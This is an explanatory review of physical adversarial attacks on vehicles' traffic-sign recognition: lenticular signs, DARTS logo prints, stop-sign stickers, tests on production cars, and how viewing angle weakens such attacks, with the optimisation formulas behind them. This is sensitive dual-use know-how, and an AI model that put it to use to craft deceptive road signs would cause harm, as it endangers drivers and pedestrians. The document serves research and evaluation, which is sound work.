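Moving the border to a smaller angle lengthens the disagreement. At 2 degrees, the driver crosses the border at 28.6 metres and the windscreen camera at 22.9 metres, so they see different pictures for 0.41 seconds. But they are then less than half a degree apart, and near the border a lens shows some of both pictures. If this mixed zone were just one degree wide, the driver and the camera could not each see a different picture clearly until the car was about 11 metres away. With a two-degree zone, the distance would be 5.6 metres. Whether the attack works at all could depend on the zone's width, which has not been measured.

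The sign's height adds to the blending. A 60 cm sign is three times as tall as the gap between the driver's eyes and the windscreen camera. Unless the printer has corrected the strips for distance, the top of the sign reaches the 5-degree border well before the bottom does. The driver would then see parts of both pictures from 14.9 metres to 8.0 metres, and the camera would from 12.6 metres to 5.7 metres. The driver would never see the whole of one picture while the camera saw the whole of the other.

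A lens with a narrower angle of observation could also lower the required separation, since the minimum is a quarter of the lens's full angle. A lens with a full angle of 4 degrees would need only 1 degree, but each picture would fill a band only 2 degrees wide. Seen from the sign, the windscreen camera is 1 to 2 degrees from the driver at distances between about 11.4 and 5.6 metres. The driver's angle to the sign grows by about 5 degrees over that stretch, so the driver would see the picture change two or three times.

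The road's slope also matters. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that gradient and camera pitch both affect how high a sign appears in the camera's image. Camera pitch doesn't change which strip a lenticular sign shows, because that depends only on the camera's position. A steady 3% gradient, however, shifts both the driver's and the camera's viewing angles by about 1.7 degrees. The angle between them stays almost the same, but the place where the picture changes can move by many metres. Tilting the sign can correct for this on one road, as long as the post stays straight.

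### A sign at the driver's eye height

Sitawarin and colleagues answer the worry that the driver might see the picture change by considering a flat road with the sign at the driver's eye height. This works for the driver in the example, whose eyes are level with a sign centred at 1.1 m. But the angle between driver and camera at 25 metres is still only 0.5 degrees with the windscreen camera and 1.8 degrees with the roof camera. The windscreen camera now reaches 12.5 degrees, though only 0.9 metres from the sign. The roof camera reaches that angle at 3.6 metres and passes the upper limit of 25 degrees at 1.7 metres, so it meets the paper's own condition for only about 0.14 seconds at 50 km/h.

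A roof camera is still the attacker's best case, because a sharp print might work with less separation than the paper requires. If the mixed zone extended one degree to either side of the border, a driver at zero degrees could stay just outside it while the camera captured the second picture cleanly at 2 degrees or more. The roof camera reaches 2 degrees at about 23 metres, or 1.7 seconds before the car passes the sign at 50 km/h, but the windscreen camera doesn't reach it until 5.7 metres. These distances are for the centre of the sign and would need correcting for its top and bottom.

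The sign would also be suspiciously low. Centred at 1.1 m, a 60 cm sign has its bottom edge at 0.8 m, well below the British and American minimums for speed-limit signs, and a parked car could easily hide it. Drivers' eye heights also vary. In the French measurements, the range covering 90% of drivers is 26 cm, more than the 20 cm between the eyes and the windscreen camera in the example, so a sign at the right height for one driver is too low or too high for many others.

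### Who else sees the sign?

On a public road, the attacker can't choose who looks at the sign. If the regular sign is again at 2.1 m and the border is halfway between a driver's eyes at 1.1 m and a camera at 1.3 m, anyone at a given distance whose eyes are higher than about 1.2 m sees the false sign meant for the camera. That includes most of the drivers Dupuis and colleagues measured, most adults on the pavement and anyone driving a truck.

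A front-seat passenger's eyes are at roughly the same height as the driver's, so horizontal ridges would usually show them both the same picture. Vertical ridges might show them different pictures because the passenger sits on the other side of the camera, so one of them could see a speed limit that the other couldn't.

A roof camera leaves more room for the border between the two pictures. If the border were at the line of sight from an eye height of 1.5 m, nearly all the car drivers in the French sample would be below it and the roof camera above it, at least at that distance. But truck drivers and many pedestrians would also see the camera's picture.

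### A plastic lens sheet at night

Ordinary road signs have retroreflective sheeting, which reflects headlight beams back towards the vehicle. Sitawarin and colleagues made their signs with photo paper behind a plastic lens sheet. Photo paper normally scatters light in many directions, so these signs might look dull beside real ones under headlights.

The lenses complicate this because they focus incoming light as well as the viewer's line of sight. Light from a distant headlamp enters each lens at one angle and falls in a narrow line on the print. The driver's eyes are higher than the headlamps, so they see a slightly different line. The driver may see a bright picture if the two lines are close together. But if the lines fall on opposite sides of the border between the two pictures, the headlamp mainly lights one picture while the driver looks at the other, which could appear dark. How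 noticeable this is would depend on how far the light spreads inside the plastic and paper, which the indoor photographs don't show.

Even with proper sheeting, a driver's height above the headlamps affects how well they see a sign at night. The Department for Transport says high signs receive little light from dipped headlamps, and that truck drivers are at a particular disadvantage because they sit far above their lamps. Dirt makes an unlit reflective sign even harder to see, because the light has to pass through the sheeting twice. A ridged surface might also collect more dirt than a flat one.

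### The test that would settle it

A test on a closed road could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. The researchers would first photograph the lenticular sign indoors from a series of closely spaced angles, to find where the picture changes and how wide the mixed zone is. They would then mount the sign at a regulation height and drive towards it from at least 50 metres away with two synchronised cameras, one at the driver's eye position and one where the car's camera sits. Recording the distance for every frame would show how far from the sign the two views differ.

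The main result should be the share of frames in which the eye-level camera records one whole picture and a classifier confidently reads the other from the car's camera. This share should be calculated over every frame from the approach, including those in which the software finds no sign, because leaving out failed detections would overstate the attack's success. The researchers should repeat the drive with a roof camera, a taller car and a truck, then with the sign at eye height, on a slope and at night under dipped headlamps. People in the driver's seat who don't know the test's purpose should say what the sign showed and whether it changed.

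Based on the geometry, if the border is at 5 degrees, the driver and the windscreen camera should see different pictures for a few frames at most, and perhaps for none in which both pictures are whole. If they saw cleanly different pictures for a second or more, that would show that one of the assumed heights is badly wrong or that the lenses behave differently outdoors. The roof camera's result is harder to predict because it depends on how sharply the print changes from one picture to the other.

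## How can a harmless-looking print be read as a traffic sign?

A flat print works even when the driver and the camera view it from the same angle. The driver sees a company logo with slightly blotchy colours, while the car's software classifies the same picture as a "no overtaking" sign. In DARTS, Sitawarin and colleagues made such prints as well as the lenticular signs, and tested the flat ones from a moving car. They attacked a 2018 research system with a circle detector and a small classifier, so their success rates apply to systems of that period. Later attacks reuse the main parts of their method for computing the prints.

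### Starting from a logo or a blank disc

Most earlier attacks on sign recognition started with a real traffic sign and altered it until the classifier misidentified it as a different one. Sitawarin and colleagues also started with pictures that aren't traffic signs. They call this an out-of-distribution attack because the starting picture is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

A classifier trained only on traffic signs can mistake a harmless-looking print for a sign because it has learned only to tell 43 signs from one another. It assigns every picture to one of those 43 classes, even a logo, hubcap or shop front, and no training example determines where the boundary between "speed limit 60" and "turn left" falls among such pictures. It usually classifies an unaltered logo with low confidence, so the class an attacker wants may not score far below the top one.

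In an example from the extended abstract *Rogue Signs*, the classifier labeled an ordinary logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the pipeline discarded it as a false detection. After Sitawarin and colleagues altered the logo, the classifier labeled it "stop" with a confidence of 1.0, and the pipeline accepted it. In Germany, where the training pictures come from, bicycle warnings are triangular and stop signs are octagonal. The detector looked for circles, but the pipeline did not check whether the outline it found matched the predicted class.

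The team computed three types of print. For a logo attack, they changed a well-known logo as little as they could. For a custom-sign attack, they took a plain orange, white or blue disc and chose a shape, such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!", for the program to fill with any colours. They also altered real traffic signs, for comparison with earlier work. All three are white-box attacks.

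### Giving the target class a lead

Let $x$ be the starting picture and $\delta$ the change, one number to add to each of its 3,072 colour values. For every type of print, the program searches for the $\delta$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}F\big(\tau_i(x+M\cdot\delta)\big)+\max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_p,\,L\big)$$

The term before the plus sign is small when the classifier outputs the wrong class the attacker wants with high confidence, and the term after it is small when the picture changes only slightly. These aims conflict, and the constant $c$ sets how much visible change the attacker will accept for a more reliable misreading.

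$F$ is the logit loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It compares the raw score of the target class $T$ with the score of its strongest rival:

$$F(x)=\max\Big(\max_{j\neq T}\phi_j(x)-\phi_T(x),\;-K\Big)$$

Suppose a classifier knows only three signs, the attacker wants "no overtaking", and $K$ is 4. With invented scores, the search might go like this:

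| Stage | Speed limit 60 | No overtaking (target) | Turn left | $F$ | Confidence in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered logo | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 13% |
| After a few steps | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 64% |
| Later | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 | 97% |
| Later still | 0.2 | 6.5 | 0.9 | −4.0 | 99% |

At the start, the strongest rival is "speed limit 60", so $F = 2.0 - 0.5 = 1.5$. A positive value means the target is behind. After a few steps the target leads by 1.0 and the classifier already gives the wrong answer, but with only 64% confidence. The search goes on until the lead reaches 4, by which time "turn left" has become the strongest rival. In the last row the lead is 5.6, but $F$ can't fall below $-K$, so a larger lead no longer lowers the sum. The program can then lower it only by making the change less visible.

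Carlini and Wagner set $K$ to zero for their own attacks, so the target's score only has to match the highest other score. That is enough on a computer, where the classifier receives the altered picture exactly as computed. On a road, a cloud or a slightly different crop could be enough to reverse the result. When Sitawarin and colleagues doubled $K$ for their altered traffic signs, the success rate under simulated road conditions rose from 36.65% to 50.91%, but the average change to the picture grew by a third.

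Raw scores guide the search better than confidences, because confidences hardly move while the target is far behind. If the target's score is 10 below that of a single rival, its confidence is about 0.005%, and halving the gap to 5 raises it only to about 0.7%. The logit loss halves over the same step, which gives the program a clearer measure of progress. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible losses on pictures of handwritten digits. The worst needed changes about three times as large as the best, and the logit loss was among the best.

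### Where the change may go and how large it may be

The mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones with the same width and height as the picture. Multiplying the change by the mask removes the change wherever the mask is zero. For a logo, the ones cover only the disc, since an attacker can print on a sign but not on the sky behind it. For a custom sign, the ones cover only the chosen shape, such as a heart or a line of text, so the colours inside that shape must cause the whole misreading.

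The term $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ measures the size of the change. Sitawarin and colleagues mainly used the sum of the absolute changes to all 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. This sum averaged 37.71 for the altered traffic signs, which is about 1.2% of the brightness range per number if spread evenly. The actual changes are less even, but in most examples no pixel changed by more than 0.3.

A very small change is useless to the attacker because printing and filming would wipe it out. The lower limit $L$ therefore removes any benefit from shrinking the change below that size, so the program can then work on causing the misreading. For custom signs, the team set $c$ and $L$ so high that size hardly mattered and only the mask limited the change. A driver would then see a garishly painted disc that doesn't resemble a traffic sign.

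### Averaging over many views

The remaining part of the sum, the average over $\tau_1$ to $\tau_B$, makes the print usable outdoors. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method and called it expectation over transformation. At the time, an ordinary adversarial example often stopped working if the picture was slightly rotated, darkened or enlarged, and some researchers concluded that physical attacks were not a practical threat.

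Athalye and colleagues put those disturbances into the optimisation itself. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a range of possible transformations, each of which turns the picture into what a camera might record from some position in some light. The program looks for the altered picture $\tilde{x}$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log P(T\mid\tau(\tilde{x}))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[d(\tau(\tilde{x}),\tau(x))\big]$$

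The first expectation is the average log-probability of the target class over all the views. The second is the average visible difference $d$ between the altered and the original picture, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The program can't check every possible view, so at each step it averages over a random batch. A change to one pixel that helps in a single view and does harm in the others gains almost nothing on average, so the program ends up keeping the changes that help in nearly every view.

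To show that this works on real objects, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern computed to make a classifier label it a rifle, a target chosen at random. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the turtle was classified as a rifle 82 times, as another wrong object 16 times, and as a turtle twice. The method was less reliable on a printed baseball, which was classified as its target, "espresso", in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the work as perhaps the first to show that a pattern on a complex solid shape can mislead a classifier from different angles. Making a pattern work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object's appearance.

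Sitawarin and colleagues simulate three disturbances. A perspective transformation moves the four corners of the picture, as happens when a camera photographs a sign from one side or from below. A brightness adjustment adds the same amount to every pixel. Resizing imitates printing the 32 by 32 pixel pattern as a large poster and then reducing it to 32 by 32 pixels again through the camera, and each step blurs the picture somewhat. All three are smooth enough for the program to work backwards through them to calculate how each pixel of the original affects the result.

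The team also ran the optimisation without the perspective and brightness changes. Of the altered traffic signs made that way, 31.89% fooled the classifier as digital files, but the success rate fell to 6.26% when the files were randomly transformed. When the optimisation included a wide range of simulated perspectives, the success rates were 51.79% and 44.88%, and the average change to the picture was 37% larger.

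### From 140 logos to two posters

In the main simulation, the team made 20 altered versions of each of seven logos, with each version meant to be classified as a randomly chosen traffic sign. As unchanged digital files, 120 of the 140 examples (85.71%) were assigned the target class. The team then applied ten random transformations to each example, and the classifier gave the target class for 65.07% of the resulting 1,400 pictures. Attacks that altered real traffic signs succeeded less often, with rates of 54.34% for 440 unchanged files and 36.65% under random transformations. This fits the idea that a classifier is more vulnerable where it has no training data, though seven logos are weak evidence for a general rule.

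For the road test, the team chose two prints of each type that had done well in the simulation. They made posters 76 cm wide and fixed them to a pole, two metres up, on the left of the road. A car with a camera behind the windscreen approached from about 25 metres at roughly 16 km/h, and the pipeline processed every fifth frame. As a black-box test of transfer, the team then ran the same videos through a second network, which they hadn't used to compute the prints.

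| Type of print | Drive-by, network used to compute the print | Drive-by, second network | Simulation, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 52.50% | 32.73% | 14.28% |
| Custom sign | 96.51% | 97.71% | 3.33% |
| Altered traffic sign | 92.82% | 96.68% | 7.14% |

The first column of results averages two signs over three runs each. The second gives only the better sign of each type, so some of its figures are higher. The paper's claim of success rates above 90% in real-world tests holds for the custom signs and the altered traffic signs. The logos, which passers-by are least likely to notice, worked in about half of the counted frames.

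The reported rate counts only frames in which the detector found a sign. At 16 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in 5.6 seconds, so the pipeline processes about 34 frames per approach. At 50 km/h, it would process only about 11. If the detector found the poster in 20 of the 34 frames and the classifier gave the target class in 19 of those 20, the reported rate would be 95%, although the attack had worked in only 56% of the 34. Sitawarin and colleagues do not say how many frames they left out.

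The samples may also be tiny. *Rogue Signs* reports slightly different figures from a similar drive: 56.60% for logos, 95.24% for custom signs and 95.74% for altered traffic signs. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 30 of 53 frames, 20 of 21 and 45 of 47. The true counts may be multiples of these, but neighbouring frames filmed as the car approaches a sign are nearly identical, so even a few hundred would be weak evidence about other signs, roads or weather.

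Against the second network, only 6 of the 180 simulated custom signs worked as unchanged files, yet the chosen custom sign succeeded in 97.71% of detected frames on the road. Selection explains much of this gap. The road figure measures how well a hand-picked sign performed, not the chance that a newly computed sign will work. An attacker can select in the same way, since each example takes about a minute to compute and only one has to work. The two networks had also learned from the same pictures, so a sign made to fool one would transfer more easily to the other than to a carmaker's closed software.

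Logos did better than altered traffic signs in the white-box simulation but much worse on the road. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that one of their logos had a difficult target class. They also note that each altered traffic sign was a speed limit sign meant to be read as a different speed limit, which may have been easy. Two signs of each type are too few to separate the effect of the starting picture from that of the target.

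The circle finder also helped the attacker, because a logo only had to be round to reach the classifier. A detector trained on whole street scenes gets many examples of logos and wheels as background, and an attacker would have to fool it as well as the classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues left learned detectors to future work.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack on sign recognition is slightly older. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) called it Robust Physical Perturbations in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Like DARTS, it uses a mask, a penalty on the size of the change and an average over many views. Eykholt and colleagues thought that simulated transformations alone would miss some physical effects, so unlike DARTS, their method also uses photographs of real signs taken at various distances and angles and in different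 light. It also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce accurately.

The researchers shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, reasoning that people often see graffiti on signs and ignore it. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, a classifier for 17 American signs classified it as "speed limit 45" from all 15 test positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. It made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames sampled from videos filmed in a car travelling at up to 32 km/h. Stickers that spelled out "LOVE" and "HATE" worked from only 10 of the 15 positions. New stickers made a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, read the stop sign as "speed limit 80" from 12 positions and in 87.5% of the sampled frames.

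Eykholt and colleagues had no detector and cropped the sign out of every picture by hand. When they varied the crop at random but kept most of the sign in it, the average success rate fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the other. From the 15 positions, the American classifier's confidence in "speed limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%. A system with a confidence threshold close to one, as Sitawarin and colleagues suggest, would have rejected all of these readings, so the attack would have hidden the stop sign without producing a false speed limit.

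DARTS improved on this by needing only one picture of the starting object, instead of a set of photographs, and by using a program, though a simple one, to find the sign in the video.

### Speed limits that look worn

Neither team tested a car's own software, but Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) did in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, using an extended version of the DARTS method. They worked at Harman, a car electronics supplier. They altered only speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised no other signs.

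Morgulis and colleagues changed the average over views in two ways. They say DARTS fixed its set of random transformations before the search began. They drew a new batch at every step, so the pattern had to work in tens of thousands of different views. They also adjusted brightness by multiplying pixel values instead of adding to them. Adding 0.2 to every pixel turns a black digit with a value of 0.05 into a grey one at 0.25, which sunlight does not do. Multiplying by 1.2 leaves the digit at 0.06, still black, and makes the lighter areas brighter.

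Another new term keeps the change grey. With $\delta_0$, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ as the changes to the red, green and blue values of a picture $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide, the penalty is

$$L_{gs}=\frac{1}{2HW}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\lVert\delta_0-\delta_i\rVert_2$$

Morgulis and colleagues added a measure that is zero when red, green and blue change by the same amount at each pixel. They did so because the usual measures of a change's size don't reliably predict whether people will notice it. A small red spot on a white sign can score lower than a pale grey change that most people would overlook. The team judged by eye that black digits on white with some irregular grey shading look like a weathered sign.

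The researchers had no access to the car's software and at first expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on it. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, filmed the screen from various distances and angles, and gave the pictures to a classifier that they hadn't used to compute the signs. A candidate passed if this classifier misread the candidate in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 passed, and the researchers chose the final signs from these by hand.

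A production car drove past the printed signs for several laps of a test track in the Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h. Around 40% of the signs fooled its recognition system, and they did so on almost every lap. The car used its own detector and classifier, so neither hand-cropping nor a crude circle finder can explain this result.

The 40% is a share of the signs that survived both rounds of selection, not of the 1,500 candidates. It also includes an unplanned effect, in which the recognition system froze for about a minute, so the share of signs that produced the intended false limit may be smaller. On the other hand, the team counted a sign as a failure if the car didn't react to it at all, although missing a speed limit could also matter on a road. They tested only one unnamed car, with 2019 software.

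### What has changed since

Learned detectors were hard to fool at first. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Lu and colleagues showed in 2017 that YOLO and Faster R-CNN withstood the stop signs made by Eykholt's team. Lu's team later fooled both, but only with large, obvious changes across the sign. In 2018 Chen and colleagues combined the Carlini and Wagner attack with expectation over transformation to make Faster R-CNN mistake a stop sign for a person or a sports ball. Detectors are therefore vulnerable as well, but the early successful attacks required conspicuous changes that the DARTS logos, which only had to be round, did not need.

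Test data have improved more slowly. According to the survey, most attacks up to 2023 still targeted classifiers, commonly using two collections of sign pictures from 2011. Some newer studies use a Chinese collection of 100,000 street images with 221 types of sign, which lets researchers test detection and classification together.

Researchers have also tried harder to make the change look natural or to put it where drivers are less likely to notice it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) confines the change to the edge of a traffic sign and leaves the symbol in the middle, where drivers look, untouched. A segmentation model, which divides a picture into separate objects, finds the edge, and a neural network generates the pattern. The attack worked on four types of classifier when the attacker knew the model. The study also reports that patterns made for one classifier could fool others, and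 it includes tests with printed signs.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* presents DiffSign, the closest successor to the DARTS logo. Its patterns look like advertisements or street art and could appear on a T-shirt or the back of a van, so the attacker wouldn't need to put up a pole or deface a real sign. The paper reports that the patterns also worked against two commercial recognition systems, whereas the DARTS logos were not tested on commercial systems.

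## What does a change of viewing angle do to a misleading print?

A print on a T-shirt or the back of a van seldom faces a car's camera squarely. At an angle, it appears narrower and covers fewer pixels in the camera's image. A person can still read a traffic sign that has lost much of its detail this way, but the loss may remove the fine pattern that makes a classifier misread it.

### What an oblique view takes away

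A flat sign looks narrower as it turns away from the viewer, an effect called foreshortening. If the sign turns on its post by an angle $\theta$, its apparent width is multiplied by $\cos\theta$, while its height stays almost the same. The sign appears at 87% of its full width at 30 degrees, half at 60 and about a third at 70.

The number of pixels also depends on the distance and the camera. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, simulate a camera with a 60-degree field of view. If such a camera records 1,920 pixels across that field, its focal length, expressed in pixels, is $f = 960/\tan 30^\circ \approx 1{,}663$. A sign of width $w$ at distance $d$ then spans $n$ pixels:

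$$n = \frac{f\,w\cos\theta}{d}$$

For a 60 cm sign near the middle of the image, the widths in pixels are:

| Distance | Facing the camera | Turned 30° | Turned 60° | Turned 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 25 m | 40 | 35 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 m | 100 | 86 | 50 | 34 |
| 5 m | 200 | 173 | 100 | 68 |

Each pixel records the average of the light that reaches it. The patterns in DARTS are 32 cells wide, so each cell measures 1.9 cm on a 60 cm sign. At 25 metres, a sign that faces the camera is 40 pixels wide, which is just enough for its 32 columns of cells. If the sign turns by 60 degrees, it is only 20 pixels wide, so some pixels cover more than one column. If one column is 0.2 darker than the original picture and the next is 0.2 lighter, a pixel that covers both equally records no change.

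The software then resizes the picture and mixes neighbouring colours again. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that this mixing causes much of the drop in an attack's effect when its scale changes. They group the pixels into larger blocks of one colour and let the optimisation move the borders between blocks. Larger blocks survive resizing better, but they leave the attacker fewer details to adjust.

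The digits on a speed-limit sign are already large blocks. If their strokes are 5 cm thick, a vertical stroke viewed from 25 metres covers 3.3 pixels in the camera's image from the front and 1.7 pixels at 60 degrees. A driver with normal eyesight can make out details of about 7 mm at that distance, so the number remains easy to read. The driver may also see a pattern that the camera misses, because a driver could make out cells 5 mm wide from 17 metres, while this camera can record them only within about 8 metres.

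On a straight road, distance degrades a misleading print far more than viewing angle does. Even at 10 metres, a sign 3 metres to the side looks only 4% narrower to the driver than it would face-on. If the sign is parallel to the camera's sensor, the camera's image doesn't show even this narrowing, because a lens without distortion projects the sign as a scaled copy of itself wherever it falls in the image. Strong foreshortening occurs only at a bend or junction, with a camera that faces sideways, or when someone has turned the sign on its post.

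### How quickly attacks weaken

Lennon and colleagues tested adversarial patches, which are self-contained patterns that an attacker places somewhere in a scene. They pasted the patches into photographs digitally and turned them in steps of 3 degrees. At each step, they checked whether a classifier gave one of 15 chosen wrong classes for 320 photographs. Although this was a white-box test, which favours the attacker, the success rate fell steeply at about 60 degrees and was zero for almost every patch by 70 degrees.

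Including oblique views in the optimisation gave a limited improvement. For the five easiest target classes, average success over the full 180 degrees rose from 34% to 52% when the simulated views extended to 60 degrees on either side. A patch that always worked up to 60 degrees and never beyond would average 67%. The same kind of optimisation helped much more when the patch was rotated like a steering wheel, raising the average from 8% to 81%, probably because this rotation leaves all the detail in the picture.

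A patch turned by 60 degrees also fills half as much of the photograph, while the object it is meant to override stays the same size. A print on a road sign might therefore still mislead the software at larger angles, because the software crops the image to the sign before classifying it.

Other patches failed much sooner. In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021) made a patch to hide pedestrians from a detector. They pasted it onto people in one camera's pictures and calculated how it would look from other cameras. On Wildtrack, a public collection in which seven cameras film the same pedestrians, the patch cut the share of people detected by 94% in the view where they had pasted it, and by 84%, 48% and 47% in three other views. With a second group of cameras, the cuts were 78% in the original view and 58% and 9% in the others.

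The Wildtrack cameras differ in more than angle, and the detector found only 8% to 44% of the people even without a patch. Tarchoun and colleagues therefore took their own photos of 18 people, from seven angles and two distances. Without a patch, the detector found everyone. The patch hid 61% of the people in the original view but only 8% and 7% in the views 30 degrees to either side.

Foreshortening alone can't explain these figures, because it removes only 13% of the width at 30 degrees. The patch worked better again at 85 degrees, where it hid 29% on one side and 17% on the other. A second patch, computed from both the original view and one of the 30-degree views, hid nobody in that 30-degree view. Each view had at most 36 photographs, so one photograph changes the result by nearly three percentage points.

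In other tests, printed patches still worked at angles of up to 30 degrees. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches worn by volunteers worked best from the front but still worked acceptably at 30 degrees to either side. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a patch on a real "speed limit 20" sign, photographed from 1 to 5 metres away and at up to 30 degrees. Across all positions, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%. *The Outline of Deception* also reports that its printed edge patterns kept working from different angles.

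### Printed signs at up to 60 degrees

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran much more extensive outdoor tests in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They computed altered signs to mislead YOLO v5, a detector they had trained on Chinese street images. Besides the usual simulated views, they added blur to imitate a shaking camera and lowered the resolution to imitate a distant sign. They then had the signs made in the regulation size and material.

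The team tried four attacks. One hid a 40 km/h sign from the detector, one made the detector mistake it for any other sign, and one made the detector read it as 60. The fourth used a meaningless pattern meant to make the detector report a limit of 5. They filmed the signs from up to 30 metres away, at up to 60 degrees to either side, in sun, under cloud and at night. They collected more than 100,000 frames, with over 200 for each combination of conditions.

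Angle mattered more for some attacks than for others:

- The appearing attack lost much of its success at large angles and distances, and by day it almost always failed beyond 25 metres.
- The sign meant to read 60 worked best at 10 to 20 metres and within 45 degrees. Large angles hurt it mainly when it was very close or far away.
- The hiding attack worked best in sun. Under cloud, its success fell to 50% at 15 to 20 metres on one side, between 45 and 60 degrees, but also at 25 to 30 metres from the front.
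- The attack that aimed at any wrong sign showed no clear pattern with angle.

Jia and colleagues attribute the differences to what each pattern has to do. A pattern that hides a sign or causes any error only has to remove features that the detector relies on. A pattern that produces a chosen sign also has to imitate that sign's features, and these have to survive printing and filming.

They also raised the signs from 1.5 to 5.5 metres and filmed them from straight ahead. At 20 to 25 metres, the success rate of the sign meant to be read as 60 rose from 54% to 96%. Within 10 metres, it fell by 45 percentage points. For a camera at the height of the lower sign, raising the sign changes the vertical angle by about 10 degrees at the longer distance. That makes the sign look only 1.5% shorter, so a different background or different light on the sign is more likely to have caused the change. The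 4-metre rise is also 20 times the assumed height gap between a driver's eyes and a windscreen camera.

In a driving test at 20 to 30 km/h, within 30 degrees of straight ahead, the sign meant to be read as 60 succeeded in 92.87% of the frames in which the detector reads the unaltered sign correctly. The hiding attack succeeded in 96.48% of all frames and the appearing attack in 60.48%.

Even from straight ahead, a sign that fooled one detector could fail to fool another. The sign meant to be read as 60 succeeded in 59% of frames on Faster R-CNN, 2% on RetinaNet and none on CenterNet. The team also drove a 2021 production car past the sign meant to go undetected and the sign meant to cause any error. The car's display did not show the limit of 40 for either sign.

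### Patches designed for many angles

An attacker can also try to make a pattern less sensitive to angle. In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) work with text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Earlier attacks used these models to generate stop signs with the wrong colour, shape, lettering or pattern, which detectors often still reported as stop signs. Most of these patches worked best from near the front. Adding "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" to the description made them less effective.

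The researchers instead taught the model a new word. A text-to-image model represents each word as a list of numbers, and their program adjusts the numbers for one invented word while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It generates a patch, warps the picture to one of nine horizontal angles between −75 and 75 degrees, and runs YOLO v5 on it. If $c$ is the detector's confidence that it sees a stop sign and $y$ is the confidence the attacker wants, the loss is

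$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\max(y-c,\,0)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. Views that already reach the wanted confidence add nothing to the loss, so the program works on the angles where the patch is weak. An attacker can then add the finished word to other descriptions without repeating the training.

For the physical test, the team printed 25 patches from each text-to-image method on office paper and placed them beside a road. They viewed each patch from a fixed distance at 15 angles between −70 and 70 degrees. The table gives the average success over all angles and five detectors. NDDA and MAGIC are two earlier text-to-image attacks, and the last row is an older type of patch with directly optimised pixels.

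| Method | Simulated, −90° to 90° | Printed, −70° to 70° |
|---|---|---|
| NDDA | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| NDDA with the new word | 36.0% | 51.8% |
| MAGIC | 26.3% | 22.7% |
| MAGIC with the new word | 32.5% | 65.9% |
| Older patch | 5.5% | 0% |

The outdoor test left out the views closest to edge-on, so the printed patches did not necessarily work better than the simulated ones. The average also combines very different results from different detectors. With the new word, MAGIC's printed patches succeeded 89.6% of the time on one detector and 27.7% on another.

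Ji and colleagues trained only on horizontal angles, so their results don't establish how the patches look to cameras at different heights. They also tried optimising a patch's pixels directly for several angles. Those patches did well at the angles and on the detector used in training, but poorly at other angles and on other detectors.

### Angle as a switch

Some attackers might want a pattern that works only in certain views. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, compute a single change to a picture that makes a classifier give a different chosen answer after each of several transformations. The objective is

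$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x+\delta;\theta_i)),\,y_i^{*}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\delta$ the change and $f$ the classifier. $T$ transforms the picture, and $\theta_i$ is now a setting of that transformation, such as half size or double size. The attacker wants the classifier to output the class $y_i^{*}$ at that setting, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when it does. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change to each colour value small.

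Expectation over transformation uses a similar sum, but with the same wrong class as the target in every view. In this version, each view has its own target. One of the targets can be the correct class, so that the classifier labels the picture correctly in that view and incorrectly in another.

The loss of detail that ruins an ordinary attack can also switch the classifier from one class to another. Suppose the program raises one pixel by 5 brightness levels and lowers its neighbour by 3. At full size, the classifier receives both changes. At half size, the two pixels merge into one, and the classifier receives a single change of $(5-3)/2 = 1$ level. A fine pattern can therefore push the classifier towards one class at full size. At half size it largely cancels out, and a coarser pattern in the same print pushes the classifier towards another class.

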